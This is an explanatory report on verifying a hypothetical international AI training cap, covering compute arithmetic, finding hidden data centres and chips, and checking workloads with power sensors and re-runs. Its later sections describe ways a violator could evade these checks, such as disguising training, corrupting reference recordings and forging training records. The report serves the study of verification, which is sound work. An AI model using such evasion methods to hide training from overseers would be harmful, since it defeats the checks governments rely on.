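# Which states could check an international AI agreement for themselves

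## What checking an AI agreement involves and what a state needs in order to do it

An international agreement on AI could limit countries' computing power or forbid the training of very large models. No treaty limiting AI training existed in December 2026, though researchers have proposed some. Any such treaty would need verification, which means finding out whether the other parties obey. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) define verifiability as how well the participating states can do this. They expect that governments could learn to check AI work in data centres in a few years if they made a serious effort. The participating states would be very unequal, however, because the United States has most of the world's AI chips and many other parties would have almost none.

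Suppose such a treaty contains a training cap, which limits the amount of computation that can be used to train any one model. One party has no frontier lab (a company or institute that trains the most capable models). An ally tells this party's government that a third state has broken the cap, and asks it to back sanctions at a meeting in two weeks. The ally supplies a satellite photograph of a data centre, an estimate of the site's electricity use and a one-page conclusion. The accused state denies everything, and the government has to decide whom to believe.

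### Compute, training and the arithmetic of a cap

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models. It comes from AI chips, which do huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel and which companies install by the thousand in data centres. During training, the chips repeatedly adjust a model's internal numbers until it performs well on its data. The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that it uses. Inference means running the finished model to produce answers. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often count them in H100-equivalents, where the unit is one H100 chip from the American company Nvidia.

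The size of a training run is a product of four quantities:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved × seconds

An agreement might cap a training run at 10^25 FLOP, a round number used here for illustration (the thresholds in actual proposals vary). An H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, and a well-run training job might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, a site that trained one model on 20,000 H100s for 30 days, or 2.6 million seconds, would use about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, double the cap. At 15% of the peak, the same run would use about 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is within the cap.

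The ally's photograph and electricity estimate are mainly evidence of the number of chips. They are much weaker evidence of the share of the peak, and they cannot establish that the chips trained a single model. The chips might have trained two models, each below the cap, or spent the month on inference for paying customers. Identifying the type of chip would help only in some cases. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, classifies Nvidia's H100 as fit for both training and inference, and Nvidia's weaker T4 as fit only for inference. Finding a hall full of T4s would therefore be strong evidence that the accused state is innocent, but H100s would be consistent with either guilt or innocence. Telling the two apart would require workload verification, which means checking what known chips are being used for.

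### From evidence to response

*Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) and the London research centre VERTIC, defines verification as gathering and analysing information to judge whether parties comply. It covers the response to a breach separately, under compliance and enforcement. A government dealing with an accusation has to collect information, analyse it, judge whether there was a breach and respond.

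Monitoring, or collecting evidence, produces photographs, power readings, chip sales records and inspectors' notes. Some states do it from a distance with their own satellites, sensors and signals intelligence, which arms controllers call national technical means. Analysts then use the evidence to estimate, for example, the number of chips and, from that, a range of possible FLOP totals. In the case above, an honest analyst would report a range that runs from below the cap to above it.

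Judging means deciding how much doubt is tolerable and whether a breach of a given size matters. UNIDIR and VERTIC say a verification system should have a reasonable chance of catching a militarily significant violation early enough to act. They add that what counts as significant depends on relations between the parties. Two governments could therefore accept the same analysis and reach different verdicts without either being mistaken. This makes judging harder to delegate than collecting or analysing.

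A state that suspects a violation may impose sanctions, demand an inspection, withdraw from the treaty or do nothing. To act, its government usually needs evidence it can show to its parliament and to other states, and secret intelligence often can't be shared this way even when it is correct.

### Absorptive capacity

A government may fail to make good use of evidence it already has, and research on companies offers an explanation. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) asked why some firms profit from outside discoveries and others do not. They defined absorptive capacity as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it commercially, and argued that it depends largely on what the firm already knows.

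Their case draws on psychology, including an experiment in which students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students who started with LISP. It also draws on studies of industry, which found that firms doing their own research made better use of research done elsewhere. On this view, a laboratory is valuable both for its own results and for its staff's ability to understand other people's.

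Hiring an expert helps less than one might expect. Cohen and Levinthal describe "gatekeepers", people who follow outside developments and translate them for colleagues, but the colleagues also need enough background to understand the translation. New specialists also need time to learn how the organisation works and what it needs. In a fast-moving field, a firm that stops investing can suffer what Cohen and Levinthal call lockout, where it no longer notices signs that it should start again, and catching up costs more every year. AI is moving fast enough for this to happen. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the world's AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

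A government weighing an accusation is mostly in a worse position than a firm studying a competitor's technology. A firm reading a competitor's patent seldom has to ask whether it is a forgery. The government must assess the source as well as the content, because the accused state has a motive to hide evidence and the accuser may have a motive to inflate it. It may see only the accuser's conclusion, without the intelligence behind it. It may also never learn that it wrongly believed or dismissed an accusation, whereas a firm that misjudges a technology finds out when it loses sales. In other respects the government's task is easier, because it needs to answer only one narrow question, does not have to turn what it learns into a product, and can call on universities and companies at home for help.

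For states, absorptive capacity is the ability to recognise the value of evidence about compliance, understand it and use it in a decision. How much a state needs depends on the evidence. Cohen and Levinthal allow for an extreme case in which outside knowledge is so easy to absorb that prior research makes no difference. A sealed device in a data centre that reported only "above the cap" or "below the cap" would come close to this case. Anyone could read its output, but a state would still need some reason to trust the people who designed and installed it.

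### How much capacity, and whose

The least a state can aim for is to read a report critically. In the example, an official would ask the ally what share of peak performance its analysts assumed and what the total would be at 15%. A few people who have trained models could do this, provided ministers listen to them.

To re-analyse shared data, a state needs the original image and power readings, people who can interpret them, and suitable software. It also needs a partner or organisation willing to hand over the data. If they refuse, the state can't do the analysis, however skilled its own experts are.

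A state that collects its own evidence needs satellites or a supplier of images, intelligence services, and perhaps inspectors with a legal right of entry. This is the most expensive level of capacity, and a state can have it without having the others. An intelligence agency with excellent satellites but nobody who understands data centres could photograph the accused state's site every day and still misread the images.

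A government can also get some or all of this work from others. Broadly, it has four arrangements to choose from.

It can check alone. That protects it from other people's motives and costs the most.

A state can rely on information from a great power, as with the ally's message. This is quick and cheap, but the great power decides what to share and has its own interests. With AI, the states best placed to accuse others also have the most compute over which they could be accused themselves.

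A state can rely on a treaty organisation's secretariat, its permanent staff, which includes inspectors and analysts. UNIDIR and VERTIC observe that such bodies give all parties access to techniques and data, including parties that cannot check anything themselves, and that sharing one may cost a state less than maintaining national technical means. They also report that technically advanced states tend to keep their own capacity even where an international body exists, which suggests that those states do not see the body as a full substitute.

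A state can also pool capacity with others of similar size or in the same region, as Argentina and Brazil do with a joint nuclear inspectorate. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match the United States or China in AI by itself, but that a group of them can preserve some freedom of action. A group that falls far short in building AI might still manage to check other people's AI, since the two tasks are different.

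The choice rests on a claim about preconditions, which has a strong and a weak form. The strong form is that an agreement is worth nothing to a state that cannot check it for itself. The argument is that every other arrangement ends in taking somebody's word, and that a government is most likely to need independent evidence when its usual informant has a stake in the answer. Cohen and Levinthal's finding about research gives this some support, because it implies that people who have never done the work are poor judges of it. But many states belong to arms control treaties that they could not monitor alone, which counts against the strong form.

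In the weak form, a state must know enough to judge those who check. It need not repeat an inspection, but it should be able to tell a careful inspectorate from a careless one and notice when an ally's conclusion goes further than the evidence. This requires much less than the strong form, but only if someone can assess an estimate of FLOP without being able to produce one, which may not be possible. Defenders of the weak form can reply that people judge experts every day by looking at their track records, asking whether independent experts agree, and seeing whether the experts will explain their methods and admit doubt. The disagreement is about how well these indirect tests work when the experts are few, the data are secret and the experts' employers have interests at stake.

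### Where the compute and the expertise are

Very few states could meet the strong form today, judging by where the chips are. In *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI used customs records to estimate that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so a foreign government that wanted records of how chips were used would often have to get them from one of these five American companies.

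*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) gives the newest count of countries that host AI data centres. Deloitte quotes the research as finding that 34 countries host any public AI compute and that 24 of them have compute good enough for training. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* puts the total at 32. Even 34 is fewer than one in five UN members.

The count covers only nine public cloud providers, companies that rent out computing over the internet, which together have about 70% of that market. It leaves out private clusters and government machines. OECD's *The geography of AI compute* describes a similar method and cautions that it records whether a type of chip is present at a location, not how many there are. A country with one small cloud site therefore counts the same as the United States.

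Measures of quantity show larger differences, even among rich countries. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres combined appear to hold less computing power than a single Amazon and Anthropic site at New Carlisle, Indiana. It knows of no major concentration of AI chips in operation in Australia, Italy or South Korea. According to the World Bank, in June 2025 low-income countries had less than 0.1% of the world's co-location capacity (data centres that rent space to many customers, for AI or anything else).

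Hosting a data centre gives a state only limited help in checking an agreement. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, reviewed 775 data centres outside the United States and concluded that local construction does not guarantee a country control if foreign companies run the facilities. The host state can send inspectors inside, but the operator keeps the logs and employs the people who can read them.

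A state also needs expertise, which is harder to count than chips. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) states that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess the most capable models. But estimating how much compute went into a model is a different skill from assessing what it can do, and a state might acquire it more easily. Some states are already getting practice. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* counts 21 national projects that were training models from scratch below the frontier in June 2026, more than twice as many as at the end of 2024. Engineers on those projects have had to work out how many chips a run needs, for how long and at what share of peak performance, which are the numbers in dispute in the ally's report.

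## Finding undeclared AI chips and data centres under a proposed training cap

The government in the example above knew which data centre was in dispute, but a party to a training cap also has to worry about undeclared ones. Its chance of finding them depends mostly on how low the cap is, because a violator can break a lower cap with fewer chips, which fit into a smaller and more ordinary building.

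*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a very low cap. Scher and his colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley and want to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Their draft treaty forbids training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. The limit for further training of existing models is 10^23 FLOP.

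A second rule would require any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s to sit in a declared site that inspectors can enter. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals. Each party would have 120 days to declare its clusters to a coalition led by the United States and China, giving the location, type and number of chips. But an appendix to the draft gives two years as the expected length of the search for the smallest clusters.

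Other proposals allow much more. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which name a cap. Al Ramiah and colleagues would forbid training above 10^25 FLOP. Miotti and colleagues and Anthony Aguirre would both set the limit at 10^27 FLOP and require licences from 10^25. The highest cap is 1,000 times the lowest, which is 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that Scher and colleagues put at 3 × 10^24 FLOP, would have exceeded the lowest cap but used 0.3% of the highest.

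### From a cap to a building

At the 40% of peak assumed earlier, an H100 delivers 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A day has 86,400 seconds, so a run at the lowest cap needs:

10^24 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 86,400) ≈ 29,000 chip-days

A violator could use 1,000 chips for 29 days or 100 chips for 290 days. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate about 1 kilowatt per H100, including servers, while *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives 1.3. A thousand chips therefore draw about 1 megawatt (MW). The table applies the same arithmetic to the higher caps, at 1 kilowatt per chip.

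| Cap (FLOP) | Chip-days to reach it | Site that takes 29 days | Site that takes 290 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 29,000 | 1,000 chips, 1 MW | 100 chips, 0.1 MW |
| 10^25 | 290,000 | 10,000 chips, 10 MW | 1,000 chips, 1 MW |
| 10^26 | 2.9 million | 100,000 chips, 100 MW | 10,000 chips, 10 MW |
| 10^27 | 29 million | 1 million chips, 1,000 MW | 100,000 chips, 100 MW |

Under more pessimistic assumptions, Scher and colleagues calculate that 1,000 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in 11.7 days. They assume that the chips use a less precise number format, which doubles their peak speed, and run at half of that doubled peak.

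A violator can break a cap with fewer chips by running them for longer, but only up to a point. A site with 10,000 chips could break a cap of 10^25 operations in a month and a cap of 10^26 in ten months, but it would need about eight years to reach 10^27. By then its chips would be long out of date. The two proposals with a cap of 10^27 also limit the speed of computation, one to 10^19 operations a second and the other to 10^20. Those speeds correspond to very roughly 10,000 and 100,000 H100s at their peak. A speed limit helps a state that has to check from outside, because the size of a site would itself be evidence of a breach, however long the chips had been running.

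### What satellites and public records reveal

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 MW, and that detection falls off sharply below that because of differences in cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s must remove about 10 MW of heat, usually through cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, though its computers could fit into about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside a small hall looks unusual.

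Engineers tend to cool 1,000 H100s with air-cooled chillers, which are also used on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. A satellite analyst would therefore probably pass over a site that could break the lowest cap in a month.

The evidence for the 10 MW line is thin. It comes from Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025), a program for telling data centres from other buildings. The classifier recognised every data centre above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four below it (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). The sample included none between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real limit could lie anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis of public data, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

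Finding a data centre in a country is also harder than recognising one in a photograph. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* deals mainly with sites of at least 50 to 100 MW. Even at that size, it says, analysts may fail to identify a data centre unless they already know where to look, because the buildings can be too generic. This view is more pessimistic than Koopmanschap and Barten's, and it seems the safer one for a search. A classifier is given a picture of a candidate building, but a searching state has to find the candidates first. If a program wrongly flagged one building in a thousand, searching a country with a million commercial buildings would produce a thousand false leads.

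Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that when the group can't spot a site in published images, it narrows the search with documents such as building permits, which often contain a more precise address. It then looks for cooling equipment, backup generators and substations. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that one site in Nebraska held 199,000 H100-equivalents in September 2026 and had 237 MW of power for its computers. On the assumptions above, the site could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in about five months. But the estimate draws on regulatory filings as well as images, and a government that wanted to hide a data centre would not publish the filings.

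According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI had located sites holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million AI chips. The unit is probably H100-equivalents, since Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* gives Google about 5 million of those, roughly a quarter of the world's total. Open sources could reveal more than 15%, because the project was looking only for the largest sites. But Epoch AI cautions, in a passage quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, that some sites will be too obscure to appear in news or databases, and that many small sites below 100 MW could add up to a lot of computing power.

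The level of the cap therefore determines which states can look for violations. To break a cap of 10^27 within a year, a violator needs about 80,000 chips and 80 MW. A government with commercial images and a few good analysts would have a fair chance of noticing such a site, at least if nobody had tried to hide it. At 10^25, the violator can use a 10 MW site for a month or a 1 MW site for ten months, and would presumably choose the smaller one. At 10^24, open sources would be little help in finding a small hidden cluster, so a state would need chip records, informants or secret intelligence.

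### The cost of looking

Commercial imagery is the easiest method for a state to buy. The Federation of American Scientists gives prices from roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. At the lowest price, one pass over a country of 300,000 square kilometres, about the size of Italy, would cost $4.5 million. At $300 per square kilometre it would cost $90 million, and analysts need repeated images to detect changes. Watching a few known sites is far cheaper, at hundreds to several thousand dollars per image. Identifying the main parts of a data centre requires a resolution of 50 centimetres or better. The free European Sentinel-2 images have a resolution of 10 metres and show little more than cleared land and large buildings.

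People who can interpret the images are scarcer than the images themselves. The report, by a professional imagery analyst with years of experience, describes interpretation as a barrier for newcomers. Using cheap or free images, the same analyst caught a developer in the United Arab Emirates exaggerating its progress. The developer announced in April 2025 that the steel structures of its Ajman data centre were complete, but a photograph taken less than three weeks earlier showed unfinished foundations. Measuring capacity is harder than watching construction. For xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, estimates based on the cooling equipment ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, against an expected capacity of 300 MW.

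Many states with a mapping agency or a modest military intelligence service could do this much, and some share the cost of a satellite. They would see the outside of large buildings on cloudless days. Heat-sensing satellites may also help. SatVu launched one in March 2026 with a resolution of up to 3.5 metres, but its value for finding data centres still needs research.

### Following the chips

Chip-supply tracking tries to account for every AI chip from manufacture to installation, so that a party notices when some go missing. This is easier because only a few companies make the key components and equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Three companies make that memory (SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States), and the Dutch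 company ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. Scher and colleagues would have monitors follow each new chip through fabrication, packaging, testing and assembly to a declared site. They would require any factory whose output nobody could track to stop making AI chips.

A register would give each chip an identity and a recorded holder. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that the last recorded holder be held responsible for a chip that disappears, and argues that random audits would probably catch diversion on the scale of a frontier training run. A simple calculation supports this for high caps. If 100,000 chips were missing from a register of 20 million, an inspector who checked 600 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If only 1,000 were missing, the same chance would require about 60,000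 checks, and the inspector would still have to tell a diverted chip from a clerical error.

A trusted server could also help establish roughly where a chip is by sending it a message and timing the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, the reply time puts an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an estimate that such a system would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. Almost any government could afford that, but the system works only if the chips run the necessary software. Scher and colleagues note that today's chips lack this software, that owners could decline to install it, and that its security would probably not withstand an attack by a determined state.

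Older chips are harder to find, since factory monitoring comes too late for them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that a census could fairly easily cover a very high share of them, because a small number of multinational companies hold most of the stock and have to keep records for export control. Epoch AI's figures partly support this. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it assigned 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown owners. They think further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

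A million H100s in one place could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in a month, but a cluster that big would be extremely hard to hide, and nobody suggests that the missing chips are in one place. The lowest cap is harder to check, because 1,000 chips can break it in a month. That is 0.005% of the stock, so an inventory of the world's chips would have to be accurate to one part in 20,000 to rule out a violation. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks who owns chips, but not where they are or who uses them, so even a perfect list of owners would not be enough.

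It also leaves smuggling out of its figures for China. Scher and colleagues guess that smugglers have brought 100,000 to 1 million H100s into the country. In October 2026 American authorities arrested the owner of a Californian server business over an alleged scheme to send more than $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. At about $31,000 each, the price implied by Scher and colleagues' figures, that sum would buy nearly 10,000 H100s, though this gives only a sense of scale because some of the shipments held weaker chips. *5G CATS* (2026) notes that investigators in such cases pieced the route together from shipping and payment records months or years later, by which time a violator could have finished training.

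Barnett (2026), who also co-wrote the Scher proposal, likewise considers new production much easier to track than chips already sold. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett fears that smuggled chips and states that refuse tracking could eventually make the older stock impossible to locate. However, AI chips typically stay useful for only a few years, so if monitoring of new production worked from the first day, the hidden stock would lose much of its importance within a decade. Parties would depend most on detection in the treaty's early years, when they would have the least practice at it.

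This work needs customs officers, forensic accountants and people who can tell servers apart. These skills are ordinary, the equipment is mostly databases, and the obstacle is access to records. Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United States have authority over the crucial chip companies, and transit countries such as Singapore and Malaysia hold shipping papers. A country with neither can check its own imports, but it can't count the world's chips unless the others share their records. Foreign governments could not use Western company records to count the output of China's own growing chip industry.

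*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests also using records from companies that supply data centres with specialised equipment other than chips. More states could then contribute, because a country that makes no chips may still make some of this equipment.

### Electricity records, informants and signals intelligence

AI data centres tend to draw power steadily day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. An engineer with a utility's records could search for large, flat loads with little equipment, but many innocent sites would also match. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide. Smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also have large, flat loads, and the United States alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines. A site drawing only 0.1 MW would be one among millions of ordinary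 commercial customers.

Almost every government can get electricity records at home, if its utilities are competent and obey it. Access to records abroad depends on the suspected state, which may control the utility and therefore the records. Scher and colleagues are more hopeful, because electricity data is less sensitive than most intelligence and states may agree to exchange it. They add that large power lines are visible in public satellite images. A state without a spy service could compare the electricity data with the images, and ask for an inspection if a supposed aluminium smelter used power but showed no other sign of making aluminium. Scher and colleagues say a large data centre is immediately recognisable from inside.

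Informants can reveal sites that leave no visible trace. Building and running a data centre involves hardware sellers, cooling technicians, operators and researchers, any of whom might talk. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates human sources as highly feasible within a year. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* argues that whistleblower programmes could be effective even if a violator split the work among fairly small clusters. But Koopmanschap and Barten argue that smaller sites employ fewer people and leave fewer traces. Both can be right, because a project to train an advanced model needs skilled researchers however its chips are housed. Scher and colleagues believe that only thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide have the skills to contribute to such research.

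Recruiting sources inside a closed state takes an experienced intelligence service with speakers of the language, but receiving a source who volunteers takes much less. A small country can offer a safe place to live and a secure way to make contact, and can have an engineer judge whether the story is technically plausible. But the volunteer has to choose that country, and its government may have only a single witness whom it can't name in public.

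Signals intelligence, the interception of communications, is of limited use for detecting AI training because the heavy traffic runs between chips inside the building. Koopmanschap and Barten describe the traffic that leaves it as modest and intermittent, and think that a careful operator could remove even that clue. Intercepted conversations about buying chips or hiring staff might reveal more than the chips' own traffic. Collecting them requires listening posts or access to networks, along with linguists, cryptographers and analysts who know the AI industry. The United States and China have all of this, and a few other states have substantial parts of it. Most parties would have to rely on another state's conclusions.

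### Deliberate concealment

The 10 MW threshold applies to data centres that nobody is trying to hide. If a state is hiding them, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger size would be difficult to conceal. They are very uncertain about this, partly because nobody outside the intelligence agencies knows what those agencies can detect when they combine their methods.

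Combining methods should help. If satellites, chip records and informants each had an even chance of exposing a site, and their failures were unrelated, the site would escape all three only one time in eight. But a government that sets out to deceive will try to defeat all three together, so their failures will be related and the site's real chance of escaping will be higher. An agency that finds nothing also has to judge how likely it was to find a hidden site if one existed. States that run several of these methods themselves are best able to judge this. A state that only buys images can report that it saw no large data centre, but under a cap of 10^24 that is little evidence of compliance.

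Technical progress will make undeclared data centres harder to find. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that computing per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year, so a site with the same power supply could do about four times as much computation after three years. Better algorithms also reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability, by a factor of 3 a year on the lowest estimate Barnett cites and 60 on the highest. Even at the lowest rate, the two trends together would mean that a model that needs a 100 MW site today would need a site of about 1 MW in three years. Scher and colleagues want to restrict some AI research for this reason, which would require the parties to check on researchers as well as chips.

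## Checking what a declared data centre is doing

Inspectors who enter a declared site can count the chips, but they still have to find out what the chips are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, published in July 2025 by Mauricio Baker and four colleagues, divides this problem into three questions: whether the operator did the work it declared, whether that work complies with the rules, and whether the chips also did work the operator left out. It treats the search for undeclared sites as a further question. A violator will target whichever check is weakest, so doing two of them well is no use if the third is poor.

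Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could eventually be sufficient on its own. The layers are security features inside the chips, taps on the network between chips, physical sensors combined with re-running some of the work, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. An inspection team would probably start with the building and its power cables, move on to the network and then the chips, and also talk to staff. This section ends with cryptographic proofs, which are not among the six layers.

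### Counting and sealing the chips

The number of chips in the dispute over the ally's photograph was an estimate. Inspectors can replace it with a count by comparing the serial numbers in a random sample of servers with the operator's declaration. They can then seal the server enclosures and install tamper-evident cameras, so that nobody can move chips without leaving a trace. Baker and colleagues also suggest inspecting data centres during construction, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does at nuclear facilities to check for hidden rooms and pipes.

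Counting the chips is the most conventional part of the work. Nuclear inspectors already use seals and cameras, and a state could recruit inspectors from its own data centres. It would have to trust the makers of the seals or take some seals apart to check them. The count doesn't show how the chips are used, but all the later calculations depend on it.

### Measuring one chip's current

A chip draws current in a pattern that depends on the work it is doing, and a sensor clamped around the supply cable can record that pattern without the operator's help. Analysts can train a classifier on recordings of both training and inference, or they can record only the permitted work and flag anything that looks different.

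*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested the approach that needs only examples of permitted work. The sensor was a Rogowski coil, a loop of wire that picks up changes in a current without touching the conductor. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one Nvidia H200 chip over 62 runs. The permitted work was reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. The other workloads included undisguised training, training under five kinds of disguise, and work unrelated to AI.

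Kimpson cut the recordings into five-second windows and fitted a statistical model only to the windows of permitted work. Kimpson set the alarm threshold so that 5% of a separate set of permitted recordings exceeded it. The model flagged at least 99.9% of the windows of prohibited training, including the disguised ones, although the data used to fit it included no recordings of training.

Kimpson then ran the model as a continuous monitor, which raised an alarm when it flagged three of five consecutive windows. The recordings for that day contained 192 episodes of training hidden inside permitted inference, lasting between 5 and 240 seconds. Kimpson set aside four that the recording had cut short, and the monitor caught the other 188, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

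The false-alarm figure is weak evidence about real service, because the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours. It generated text for only 29 minutes, which is too short to rule out a rate of six false alarms an hour during real service. Even at one false alarm per 8.8 hours, a site with 10,000 separately monitored chips would produce more than 1,100 an hour, so inspectors would have to look for alarms that many chips raised together. The model on the chip was also tiny by current standards, with 168 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The disguises tested were not tuned to beat the detector, and did not include the one that had most reduced detection in earlier studies.

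Those earlier studies used classifiers. Gargiulo and Kulp reached 97% accuracy from a chip's current, and Rahman and Tajdari reached 98% from the chip's own activity readings, though detection fell as low as 43% against some unfamiliar disguises. Kimpson also tested two classifiers published by Gargiulo and Kulp. One labelled every window of permitted prompt-reading as training, and the other completely missed the hardest hidden run. A government therefore can't assume that a published classifier will work on a foreign site.

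An alarm from Kimpson's monitor means only that the chip's work differs from the declaration. The chip may be training a model, but an undeclared physics calculation would also set off the alarm. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which starts an inquiry and may have an innocent explanation.

### Why someone competent must witness the recording

The monitor depends on reference recordings of permitted work. Inspectors have to make these on the operator's own chips, so the operator could interfere. Kimpson damaged the recordings in several ways to test the effect.

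Some failures were obvious. When the reference did not include idle time, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the chip sat idle, which made it useless.

Other failures gave no sign that anything was wrong. The alarm threshold is set near the top of the range of scores for recordings of permitted work. If some of those recordings secretly contain training, the threshold rises until the scores for hidden training fall below it. Kimpson added 90 seconds of training (18 windows) to 28 minutes of recordings used to set the threshold, and the detection rate for the hidden run that was hardest to detect fell to zero. The monitor also raised fewer false alarms than before, so it would have seemed to be working better to anyone watching the alarms.

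To test the monitor, an inspector has to run training that closely resembles permitted work and check that the alarm sounds. With the 90 seconds included, the monitor still flagged more than 99% of undisguised training, so it would pass a test that used only undisguised training while missing the disguised kind. This failure can also happen without cheating. When Kimpson used idle recordings to set the threshold but left them out of the fit, the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms on permitted work.

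The witness must therefore be able to confirm that the operator is not training during the recording. This probably means starting the declared jobs from known software and checking what else is running on the chip. The witness should also insist on recording several sessions, because a monitor using a short reference from a single session flagged 29% of the text generation on other days. Someone without this knowledge would see a working computer whether or not the operator was training. A state that only receives the monitor's output later can't tell whether the site is complying or the monitor is failing to detect training.

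The sensor is a smaller problem because the inspectors own it and can keep the operator away from it. The method has worked in a laboratory on one chip, but nobody has yet shown that it works on the thousands of chips in a frontier training run.

### A meter for the whole site

One meter on the site's main power supply would be much easier to install than thousands of sensors. During a large training run, the chips calculate at the same time and then exchange results, about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a steady rhythm. Inference has no such rhythm because the mix of users' requests keeps changing.

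*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program that tracks this rhythm as it speeds up and slows down, using a method from sonar and gravitational-wave searches. It detected at least 96% of simulated training runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms in 1% of cases. A simpler test for a fixed rhythm detected 98% of perfectly regular runs, but only 23% of those whose rhythm varied moderately.

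The meter must take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. A normal billing meter is far too slow, but suitable instruments are not unusual, and an electricity grid operator would employ people who understand them. The inspecting state must trust the meter's maker and whoever guards the meter. It must also know what equipment stands between the meter and the chips, since a large enough energy store could remove the signal.

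Kimpson and colleagues tested eight ways to hide training, and only one evaded the program. In its strongest form, it concealed training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a whole day the program still detected at least 87% of such runs. Hiding also increased the compute needed to train an equally good model, by 93% to 267% in small-scale experiments. A violator that would otherwise have needed 10^25 FLOP would then need roughly 2 to 4 × 10^25, and would have to find the chips for it.

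These detection rates are predictions from a computer model of a data centre. Other machinery with a similar rhythm can also trigger the detector. In April 2026 Samar Ansari, in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated power monitoring as ready to use for rough detection but not yet for identifying AI work, and said that no published study gave its false-alarm rate. The two power studies now give such rates, one from a single chip and the other from simulation.

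### Re-running a sample and accounting for the rest

Detecting training shows a breach only if the agreement bans all training. If it instead caps the size of training runs, inspectors must find out how large a run was, which they can do by repeating part of the declared work.

The operator first makes a cryptographic commitment, a short string that fixes the contents of its records without revealing them. Inspectors then choose parts of the records at random, and a trusted computer reruns the work recorded there and compares the results. Suppose an operator divides a month's work into 10,000 segments and falsifies 100 of them. Rerunning 300 segments at random would catch at least one false segment about 95% of the time, using 3% of the original compute.

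The records contain a company's most valuable secrets, so the location of the trusted computer matters. Baker and colleagues propose clusters in which the inspecting side supplies and guards the machines, and the inspected side controls what information leaves the building. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre. The parties would build and secure it together, and no party could read another's data.

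A state needs machine-learning engineers to run such checks, and preferably chips of the same type as the operator's. It could imitate the chips in software, but one expert told Baker and colleagues that this costs around 10,000 times as much. If it uses the same type of chip, it must again trust the chip's designer. A repeated run may also match the original only approximately, and researchers have found ways to forge a training record that passes a simple re-run. Baker and colleagues list tests against forgery among the unsolved problems.

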